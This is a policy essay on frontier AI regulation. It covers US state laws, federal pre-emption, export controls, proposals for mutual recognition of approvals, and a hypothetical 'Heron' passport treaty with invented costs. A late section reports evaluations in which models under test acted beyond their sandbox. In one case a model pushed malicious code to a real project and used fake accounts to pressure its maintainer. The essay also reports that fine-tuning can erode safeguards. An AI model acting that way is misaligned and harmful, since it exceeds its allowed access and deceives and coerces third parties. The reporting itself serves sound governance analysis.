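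New York and Illinois also require filings that resemble the fund directive's notifications. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a statement of its owners, offices and contacts and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. Officials don't examine the model, and the laws set no waiting period. A developer that fails to file owes each state $1,000 a day, on top of the unpaid costs. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year per state, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest developer covered.

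The template does not require states to keep their laws alike. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. A Michigan bill would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing instead of the number of operations. Illinois adds to California's rules but has barred its cities, including Chicago, from regulating frontier models.

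### How a state accepts a federal rule

Each of the three laws contains a recognition clause, which lets a developer satisfy state duties by following a federal standard. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the common procedure. Suppose Congress requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours. In California the clause would work as follows:

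1. The state's Office of Emergency Services finds the federal rule at least substantially equivalent to its own and designates it in a regulation.
2. The developer declares to the office that it will follow the federal rule.
3. From then on, a report to the federal agency within 48 hours also satisfies California's duty to report.

If a developer chooses the federal rule and reports after 60 hours, it violates California law as well as federal law, even though California's own deadline would have given it 15 days. The clauses also cover federal guidance documents, which may be voluntary but become binding under state law on a developer that chooses to follow them.

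The states open different duties to recognition:

| State | Must the agency designate a qualifying standard? | Duties that federal compliance can satisfy | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Incident reporting | None |
| New York | No | Incident reporting | The developer sends the state copies of its federal reports at the same time |
| Illinois | Yes | The whole Act, so far as the developer meets the federal standard | The federal standard must itself require equivalent outside audits |

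Illinois sets the conditions that are hardest to meet, although its law looks the most generous. It can designate only a federal standard that covers incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits together. If Congress passed the 48-hour rule alone, California and New York could accept it for incident reporting, but Illinois could not accept it at all.

None of the three states recognises another state's regime. Their recognition clauses cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance. An Illinois audit has no legal effect in New York, and a filing in New York does not replace the one in Illinois. Reporting an incident to the EU's AI Office also does not count towards a developer's state reporting duties.

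State recognition of a federal standard is closer to the EU's equivalence decisions on foreign financial rules than to a passport, because each state decides for itself whether the standard is good enough. California and New York must withdraw recognition if the standard stops meeting their conditions, and Illinois must update its guidance. A state can offer recognition on these terms without giving up much control, but a developer cannot be sure that all three states will accept the same standard.

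### Should Congress replace the state laws?

Congress could end the duplication by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject (pre-emption). The Trump administration has wanted this since 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used his order of December 2025 to pressure states over their AI laws. The order created a task force to challenge those laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's legislature voted in May 2026 to replace that law with a much narrower one, though possibly for reasons other than federal pressure.

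In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a more limited House draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft concerns state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it would probably affect all three frontier laws.

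Supporters of pre-emption argue that a patchwork of state laws raises costs and slows American companies down. The costs look modest so far, since one framework and one system card meet much of what the different laws require, and the main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for laws that states may pass next. If ten states copied the template and each added one requirement of its own, developers would face ten extra requirements, much as fund managers had to satisfy a different demand in each host state.

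Leaving the matter to the states also raises a democratic objection. A developer is unlikely to run separate safety programmes for Illinois and everyone else, so the Illinois audit will in effect cover models that people use in Texas, whose voters had no say in it. National security is another reason for a federal law, because states lack the classified information and intelligence agencies needed to judge some of the risks.

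The main argument against pre-emption is that Congress has nothing to put in place of the state laws. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. If Congress displaced the three state laws without adopting duties of its own, no frontier AI law would require developers to report dangerous incidents to any American authority. One safety group complained that the Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

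CSIS adds that states have tested ideas that Congress can now use. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and later state laws left that requirement out. Proposals for outside audits failed in California and New York before Illinois adopted them. If Congress pre-empts state laws before January 2028, nobody will find out whether the Illinois audits work.

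OpenAI has backed the shared template as a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The recognition clauses support this approach. Morrison Foerster argues that they make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly pre-empts the state laws, since developers could comply with both at once. The clauses would not protect the state laws from express pre-emption by Congress.

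Much of this dispute is about the choice between minimum and full harmonisation. Illinois could keep its audits under a federal minimum but would lose them under full harmonisation, which would give developers one set of rules in all fifty states. Full harmonisation is easier to defend if the federal rules are strong, but the administration has asked for light ones.

The elections of November 2026 changed who would write such a law. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had reported that Congress was unlikely to do anything significant about AI before the vote. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Smith expects the state patchwork to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard. Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Londono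 (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for light rules that both sides could accept. The obvious bargain would exchange federal safety duties for some pre-emption, but the state laws remain in place if the two sides fail to agree.

### A federal review that ends without an approval

For other countries, the United States is the home state of most leading frontier models. It has no procedure for approving them, but it has two voluntary arrangements for examining them before release.

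Under the agreements described earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses what leading developers' models can do and what that means for national security.

The federal arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. The agencies must develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies must also work with developers to design a framework for sharing such models early.

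A developer that finishes a model in February 2027, for example, can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access on 1 March and release the model to its first outside partners on 31 March, after the maximum of 30 days. The government helps choose these partners, which might be banks or electricity companies that need to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

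A foreign regulator could do little with the result, because the order does not provide for a certificate at the end of the 30 days and the test is classified. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could do well on it and still help someone make a biological weapon. The three American states could not accept this review under their recognition clauses either, because the order does not require developers to report safety incidents.

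The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy argues that participation will still become compulsory in practice, because a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered and because early access for partners is worth money. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the framework, even though nothing forces them to take part. OpenAI, for example, initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had approved.

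### The June 2026 access directive

The government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the directive applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees.

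A ban on sales abroad would have been simpler to follow, because a company can usually tell which country a customer is in but seldom knows the customer's nationality. If an American bank had 1,000 employees using Fable 5 and 30 of them were foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to identify and exclude those 30. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It later restored Mythos 5 for a small group of approved cyber defenders, according to Reddy.

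The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The directive had lasted 18 days, but the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September for Mythos 5.

The directive is weak evidence for Reddy's view that the voluntary framework was turning into a licence, because the government used its export-control powers and the agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework. But the directive does show that the order's promise of no licensing gives developers little protection. That promise covers only the order's own section on frontier models and does not restrict the government's powers under export law.

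A home state that regards a model as a weapon, or as an advantage over its rivals, may prefer to withhold it from other countries. The debate about passports usually assumes that the home state wants its products to sell abroad, as Luxembourg did with its funds. Host states could not use marketing rules or emergency powers to regain access to a withheld model. A Dutch hospital that relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have lost it even if the model had met every European requirement, and no Dutch or EU authority could have ordered the Commerce Department to restore it.

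The short duration is only mildly reassuring. American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else, which gave the government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. A directive that applied only to customers abroad would do less harm to the United States, so Washington could keep it in force for much longer.

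## Proposals for one country to recognise another's AI approval

California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by following a federal rule. Countries have no comparable arrangement with each other for frontier models. Governments have agreed to share research and testing methods, and outside experts have proposed going further.

The proposals differ mainly in what the receiving country would accept. Suppose Britain had a licensing authority that tested a new model on 100 tasks related to biological weapons, found that it gave useful help with three, and approved it. If Japan recognises the approval, the model can go on sale in Japan. If Japan recognises only the evidence, its officials accept the result without repeating the test but decide for themselves whether three is too many. A UCITS-style passport would require Japan to recognise the approval.

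### Certifying governments instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. It would check whether a state had put international minimum standards into law and could enforce them. In one version, a certified state would license large models, the firms that train them and the biggest data centres. Models might need a licence if training them took at least 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and this figure would change as algorithms improved.

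Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to export specialised chips to that state. Suppose a Korean carmaker designs its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country. Other members could refuse the cars even if Korea were certified. The carmaker would then have a reason to switch models, and the uncertified country would have a reason to seek certification. But customs officers can't tell by inspecting a brake which model helped design it, so they would have to rely on the carmaker's records. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods.

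A stricter version would certify only states that had written these trade bans into their own law. A state that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses some trade, so each state is tempted to leave the punishment to others. Under the stricter version, the bans would apply by default, and states would have to act together to avoid them. However, if one large market left, others could follow.

World Trade Organization rules generally allow restrictions that protect life or national security, but a ban may have to pass a necessity test. Trager and colleagues thought that bans based on agreed standards would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively. The Korean brakes would be a hard case, because one part of the test is whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and a member could test the brakes instead.

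Unlike ESMA in the Maltese case, the new organisation would examine a regulator before other countries relied on it. But an audit of a whole regulatory system could easily miss one bad approval.

### How aviation, shipping and banking enforce similar rules

The plan borrows from three existing regimes. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. Penalties come from national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of international standards. Because the FAA assesses the country rather than each airline, a careful airline can lose its American routes if its government's oversight is poor.

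The International Maritime Organization likewise audits states but has no enforcement powers. Ports enforce the standards and can detain ships from a state that fails to meet them or refuse those ships entry.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, examines both a country's laws and how well they work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks tend to scrutinise business with those countries more closely. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, credits such international coordination with limiting evasion, since money can otherwise move to a country with weaker checks.

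Trager and colleagues cited encouraging results. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the audits. Aircraft also became much safer for technical reasons, and the compliance rate doesn't measure how much money criminals still launder in those countries.

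Aviation also has something close to a passport. China's civil aviation law accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. The AI plan includes the audit and the threat of exclusion but does not clearly oblige members to admit each other's products. Certification would be a condition of entry, and members could still add requirements, as many countries do in aviation.

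### One test report for several regulators

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, made a more modest proposal. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice already prepare a safety report on each new model. Christoph wanted these reports to include a standard summary that regulators elsewhere could also use. It would specify:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested
- how much access they had to it
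- how they tried to draw out its abilities
- which statistical tests they used
- which hazards they covered.

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evaluation met its own threshold, without paying for another. Without a common format, a developer dealing with five regulators might have to prepare a separate file for each. Countries would not have to agree on how safe a model must be, and Christoph described the result as recognition "without full mutual recognition".

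The details of an evaluation matter because the same score can mean different things. A low score for dangerous abilities is weak evidence of safety if evaluators spent two days questioning a chatbot with its safeguards on, but much more reassuring if they spent a month with the safeguards off.

Christoph expected the approach to spread because it would be cheaper than maintaining a separate file for each country. He conceded that this argument applies best to countries that import AI. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer its own testing system, even at a higher cost, because local evaluators would gain experience.

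### Certificates and the bodies that check the certifiers

Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026) called for mutual recognition of core safety standards, under which countries would recognise another country's certificate for a system that met strong standards within an accepted framework. Marwala also wanted developers to keep "governance passports" as a condition of market access. These would be auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model, and would not give the developer a right to sell it. International institutions would help develop ways to verify the records, but Marwala did not say who would check the country or body that issued a certificate.

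Accreditation networks already provide this kind of cross-border recognition for other products. Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to buy software from an AI company in Toronto. A certifier audits the company against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate one another, so the bank can rely on a Canadian certifier it doesn't know.

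*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, argued that these accreditation networks must extend to AI. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has since replaced the two main networks, IAF and ILAC, and began full operation in January 2026. Its *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers a model clause for regulators' rules, requiring certificates to come from a certifier accredited by any member of Global ACI's recognition arrangement. A regulator that adopts the clause accepts foreign certificates on the same terms as domestic ones.

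The extension to AI has begun. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, has completed a pilot and is now assessing certifiers for the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Recognition between countries lags behind. IAF's *Scopes* distinguishes certificates that are "equally reliable", because the certifiers follow the same rules, from certificates that are "equivalent", because the certified organisations also meet the same standard. IAF's final list of standards for equivalent certificates included information security and sustainable timber, but not ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026 the certifier BSI announced that it held American, British and Dutch accreditations for the AI standard. One was evidently not enough for its purposes, although the other two may have been partly for marketing.

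The certificate also covers the company's management, not its models, so a developer could document its risks carefully, hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model. Faveri and colleagues therefore proposed a second certificate for the product. For a frontier model, that certificate would need a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one.

### Which proposals amount to a passport

| Proposal | What other countries would accept | What they could still demand | Who would check the issuer | Passport in the UCITS sense? |
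|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A state's whole system of AI regulation | Extra safety requirements | The International AI Organization | No, but it supplies the check on home authorities that the fund passport lacked |
| Christoph | Test results | Compliance with their own risk threshold | Evaluators would meet minimum conditions and could seek accreditation | No, evidence only |
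| United Nations University | Certificates based on core standards | Not specified | Not specified | In aim, but without the rules to make it work |
| Faveri and colleagues | Certificates for a company's management and its product | Local requirements beyond a shared baseline | Accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another | Only if the receiving state's law makes the certificate sufficient for sale |

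None of the four proposals would give a developer an enforceable right to sell a model abroad on the basis of its home state's licence. An older arrangement for electrical equipment comes closer on one point. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission organises peer reviews of testing bodies and does not let countries repeat the tests. The fund directive also aimed to stop countries from repeating each other's checks.

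### What governments have signed

No country appears to have an agreement in force to accept another's approval of a frontier model. The agreements that governments signed in 2026 concern cooperation between their AI safety institutes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is typical. It covers exchanges of information and staff, joint research and work on testing standards. It creates no legally binding rights or obligations, so Australia would not have to act on a Canadian finding that a model is safe. It also does not authorise the sharing of classified information, and it provides for disputes to be resolved by consultation rather than in court.

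Australia signed a similar memorandum with Britain (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*), and Canada signed one with South Korea (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, 2026, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*). If two institutes test a model together, each has less reason to repeat the other's work, even without a formal agreement to recognise it.

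The broadest effort is a network of ten institutes, whose members include the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan but not China. In July it completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance could lead to the common test summary that Christoph wants.

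Governments accept in principle that they should cooperate. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published on Government.nl in November 2026, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### Disagreement about acceptable risk

Countries have no agreed standard for how much risk a model may pose. In the earlier example, Britain and Japan could agree that a model helped with three of 100 dangerous tasks and still disagree about its release. They might also disagree about the test result itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, points out that tests of the same model can lead to different conclusions if evaluators classify risks differently or set different tasks.

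Christoph avoids the problem by leaving the threshold to each country, but a developer may then still need many approvals. Trager and colleagues would limit the regime to risks on which countries already agree and settle its structure within six months of a summit, while work on the standards continued. The resulting organisation might have very little to certify at first.

Faveri and colleagues would set a narrow common baseline and let countries adapt the rest. They compared this to the internet's basic protocols, which connect very different networks without standardising everything about them. The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is, because engineers can check whether two networks exchange data, but an acceptable level of risk is a political judgement. National requirements also accumulated around the fund passport through local adaptation.

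### Countries that cannot do the testing

The World Internet Conference used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for a combined category of mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 40%, or at most nine, had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. The sample was not representative, and public documents may not show what agencies do in private. But 13 of the 24 were high-income countries, so the worldwide shares are probably lower.

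Countries without testers are also the least able to notice a careless home authority. Trager and colleagues suggested that the International AI Organization could monitor companies for states that lacked the staff. They pointed to aviation, where foreign experts helped Kyrgyzstan correct its safety oversight after an audit in 2016. The weakness is that the organisation would then certify states partly based on its own inspections, so it would need to keep inspection and certification well separated.

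Christoph acknowledged that qualified evaluators are scarce and proposed a simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. This might increase the number of evaluators, but it would not guarantee them access to unreleased models.

### Secrets and rivalry

A regulator that examines a frontier model may learn how to build one. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, an international inspector who knew the method could pass it to a competitor or a foreign government. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections to the home state. They also describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency handles secret intelligence: it uses confidentiality agreements, limits access to a few staff and briefs its director privately. A state could also recommend a safety standard without explaining the technical reason for it.

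Trager and colleagues admitted that fewer countries would be persuaded by an unexplained standard, and that leading states would sometimes refuse to share information even when sharing it would benefit the public. Keeping inspections at home protects secrets but makes other countries rely on what the home authority chooses to show them, as with the classified American test of cyberattack abilities.

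Rivalry between the United States and China, the main producers of frontier models, makes the secrecy problem worse. The great powers had enough common interests to support international oversight of nuclear power and aviation, but the United States and China may each see AI inspections as a chance to study the other's companies. Trager and colleagues proposed giving more influence to the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the atomic agency does on its board for those most advanced in nuclear technology. They also suggested starting with a small club of friendly states and admitting others later. A club could form faster and share information more easily, but countries outside it would have less reason to accept its standards as legitimate.

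The history of aviation is somewhat encouraging, since 52 governments took only about a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. But trade pressure works in aviation because foreign airlines need access to the American market, and it would work much less well against a country whose AI models everyone else wants. If the United States stayed outside a similar regime for AI, members would have to give up American models to enforce their own rules. The pressure to join would be strong for a small producer and weakest for the two countries that matter most.

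Trager and colleagues treated certification as necessary but not sufficient for receiving AI exports, so even a certified state might not get the models it wanted. An order like the American one of June 2026 would still be possible.

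## A frontier AI passport drafted on the fund model and tested

Suppose 27 countries sign a treaty creating a passport for frontier AI. They include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Iceland. Britain has set up a licensing authority, and a London developer wants to sell a new model, Heron, in all 27. Britain is the home state and the other 26 are host states. The treaty, the authority and the model are invented.

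### Six draft clauses

If the treaty followed the fund rules closely, its main clauses might read as follows:

1. Authorisation: The home authority tests a named version of a model, together with the safeguards and tools that the developer will supply with it. If that version meets the common safety standard, the authority authorises it for all participating states.
2. Field covered: The common standard covers the model's dangerous abilities, what it refuses to do, its safeguards, the protection of its weights, and the tests for all of these. Host states may not apply their own rules on these subjects to a model from another participating state.
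3. Host add-on rules: Host states may apply their own marketing rules, including rules on language, labels, age checks and local contacts, if they treat domestic and foreign models alike.
4. Notification: The developer sends the home authority a file naming the host states. The authority forwards the file to them within ten working days, and sales may begin as soon as it does.
5. Supervision: The home authority supervises the model, and each host authority enforces its own marketing rules. The developer needs the home authority's approval to change anything the authorisation covers.
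6. Withdrawal: If the home authority withdraws the authorisation, the developer must stop offering the model in every participating state. A host authority that suspects a danger must first report it to the home authority. It may stop sales in its own territory if the home authority does too little.

Most of this draft comes from the 1985 directive, but its rules on notification and the host state's emergency power follow the 2009 version. Clause 2 lists the subjects it covers, which the fund directive never did.

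Clause 1 covers the model with its safeguards and tools, and leaves the interface to the host states. Its scope falls between a passport for the model alone and one for the whole chatbot.

### Rules that Heron can meet in its interface

The British authority forwards Heron's file on 15 March 2027. Canada requires menus and help pages in French as well as English. South Korea requires a label on AI-made pictures, Australia an age check at registration, and Japan a local contact for complaints.

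The developer can meet all four requirements without changing the model or its safeguards, so Britain's test results still apply to the product that people in Toronto and Seoul use. Rules of this kind cost money to follow but don't reopen the home authority's decision, so they are compatible with the passport.

Whether a rule belongs in this group has to depend on what the developer must change to comply, which the rule's title doesn't always show. A Korean law on language might require Korean menus, which affect only the interface, or it might require Heron to answer as accurately in Korean as in English, which could mean further training. Likewise, Australia's age check could keep young children out, or it could require Heron to answer teenagers differently.

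### Rules that change what the model does

Some host rules concern the model's answers. China, for example, requires providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026). *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested various models on 2,303 questions and found that Chinese models complied more closely in every category.

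A developer can meet such a rule by putting a filter around the model or by training the model further. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter in the provider's service affects only that service, while a restriction in the weights applies wherever those weights are used. If Heron's developer retrained a single worldwide version to satisfy one host, users in the other 26 countries would get that host's restriction too.

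Retraining can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small open model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, while they detected no change in English. The Korean increase was about as large when they left Korean out of the training data.

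Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from the retrained model, confirmed that it had become less safe, but the increase they found in unsafe answers was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. The model has 3.35 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the training data did not come from a national content law. Still, *SafeTune* (2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary training data with no harmful examples made a frontier model more willing to help with harmful requests.

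Suppose South Korea requires chatbots to follow its national guidelines on medical advice, and the developer trains Heron on 2,000 approved answers. If the British authority rechecked the retrained model only in English, it could miss damage to the Korean safeguards. An overall safety score might not reveal the problem either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models after narrow training of a kind known to cause wider misbehaviour, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could differ substantially in how they misbehaved.

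An outside filter that only adds refusals is much safer. It doesn't change the approved weights or give users any new dangerous ability, though it may block legitimate work. A rule that requires fewer refusals is riskier. For example, if a host state required Heron to help local security firms write attack code, the developer would have to relax a safeguard that Britain had tested.

Clause 2 forbids all of these rules, including the relatively safe filters. Few governments would sign a treaty that obliged them to admit a chatbot whose answers broke their own criminal law. A workable treaty would probably have to allow outside filters while banning host rules that require retraining or weaker safeguards.

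### A host evaluation is a second authorisation

If Japan accepts the British certificate but insists on running its own test of Heron before sales begin, the developer needs approval from both countries. Japan's test is then a second authorisation, even if Japan calls it a registration check and applies the same standard as Britain.

Japan could have good reasons to want the test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that evaluation methods are not standardised, which makes safety evidence hard to verify or reproduce. But if every host acted on that concern, the passport would only save developers from repeating the first test in full.

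Public purchasing is a harder case. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a real Japanese guideline from 2026 under which suppliers of generative AI to the government must pass a check before release and another after a major model update. Japan could keep this requirement, which binds only those suppliers, because a passport gives a developer the right to sell but doesn't oblige anyone to buy. But if Japan required the same checks for sales to every hospital, school and electricity company, Heron would be shut out of a large part of the market until it passed.

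### What 26 sets of host rules would cost

All the costs in this example are invented. Home approval costs €10 million. Each host's interface rules require translation, an age check and a local contact, which together cost €0.4 million. If a host also requires its own evaluation, the total for that host is €5 million.

| Case | Home approval | 26 host states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No host rules | €10 million | €0 | €10 million |
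| Interface rules only | €10 million | €10.4 million | €20.4 million |
| Each host also tests the model | €10 million | €130 million | €140 million |
| No passport, full approval in every state | €10 million | €260 million | €270 million |

Interface rules alone double the developer's costs. Host evaluations raise the total to €140 million, still about half the cost of 27 full approvals. That is 1.4% of one year's revenue for a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion, but a start-up might be able to afford to enter only a few countries.

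As with funds, small markets lose access first, because fewer customers have to cover a fixed cost:

break-even population = cost of entering the host state ÷ expected profit per resident

Suppose the developer expects a profit of €0.50 per resident from each version of Heron, before the costs of entry. It then needs a country of 800,000 residents to cover the €0.4 million cost of interface rules, and one of 10 million to cover a €5 million evaluation. Japan, with about 123 million people, is worth entering in both cases. New Zealand, with about 5.3 million, would bring in €2.65 million, enough to cover the interface rules but not an evaluation. Iceland, with about 400,000, would bring in €0.2 million, so even the interface rules could keep Heron out. The €10 million for home approval doesn't affect these decisions, since the developer has to pay it anyway.

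New Zealand could keep its access by dropping its own evaluation, but it would then depend entirely on Britain's. Japan could insist on testing Heron and still expect the developer to enter its market. In practice, the freedom to add host rules would benefit large countries most.

### Updates and the two-month wait

A fund's holdings change daily, but its supervisor can check them against the limits with simple arithmetic. If a fund breaches a limit for reasons beyond its control, the directive adopted by the Council of the European Communities requires it to make correcting the breach a priority, which it can usually do by selling some shares. If users find a prompt that makes Heron explain how to attack a power station, the developer has no comparable way to correct the problem.

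Suppose the developer updates Heron 24 times in its first year. Full home approval for all 24 updates would cost €240 million, more than the passport saves in the most expensive case. But if only new weights needed approval, the developer could make other large changes without it.

Developers can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. According to *Beyond Training*, they can let it reason for longer, sample many answers or connect it to tools. If Heron passed its tests with ten minutes of computing per task, the results might be a poor guide to what it could do with ten hours.

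Waiting periods matter more for AI because the most capable models improve so quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The original fund directive made managers wait two months before selling in another country. At METR's rate, the growth during that wait would be:

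2^(2 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.47

The longest tasks that the best models could manage would therefore get about 47% longer in two months. If Heron could do ten-hour tasks when Britain approved it, newer models might manage tasks of almost fifteen hours by the time Heron went on sale in Seoul. Attackers elsewhere could use Heron through British accounts while Korean companies waited to use it for defence.

The growth rate seems fairly robust, but what it means in practice is disputed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would keep two-month growth between about 42% and 53%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark results greatly exaggerate what AI does in real work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's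 measure were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported from inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure had grown more slowly than METR's trend. If Naam is right, ordinary users would lose less from a two-month wait than the calculation suggests.

The draft has no waiting period after notification, so most of the delay would come from the home examination. If the examination took six months, the length of tasks AI models can complete would more than triple in that time at METR's rate. A slow British authority could hold up Heron in all 27 countries.

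### Harm to people who never bought the product

A failed fund mainly hurts its investors, but a frontier model can also harm people who have never used it, including people in countries where it is not on sale.

In July 2026, evaluators at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models taking a cybersecurity test had acted against real people outside it. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reported no real-world harm.

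Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three break-ins into outside systems the company disclosed in July. In all four, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth case.

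Suppose a customer in Manchester uses Heron to attack an Icelandic hospital. Under clause 6, Iceland can stop sales of Heron in Iceland, but that would not protect the hospital. Iceland needs a way to get the model suspended in Britain, but under the draft it can only report the danger and hope that the British authority acts.

The incidents also weaken the case for 26 separate evaluations. Evaluators often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, as they did in Anthropic's four cases, so each new test site is another place from which the model could cause harm. If each evaluation had a 1% chance of such an incident (an invented figure), the chance of at least one incident in 27 independent evaluations would be about 24%.

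### Weights that nobody can recall

Clause 6 works only while the developer controls access to Heron, since a withdrawal cannot recall published weights.

*Beyond Training* examined twenty ways to control a model in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own copy. Further training can remove safeguards built into the model, although outside controls, such as those of a cloud provider, may survive. An authority that approves open weights should therefore test the model assuming that somebody will remove its safeguards. The authority also needs to be more certain of the result, because publication cannot be undone.

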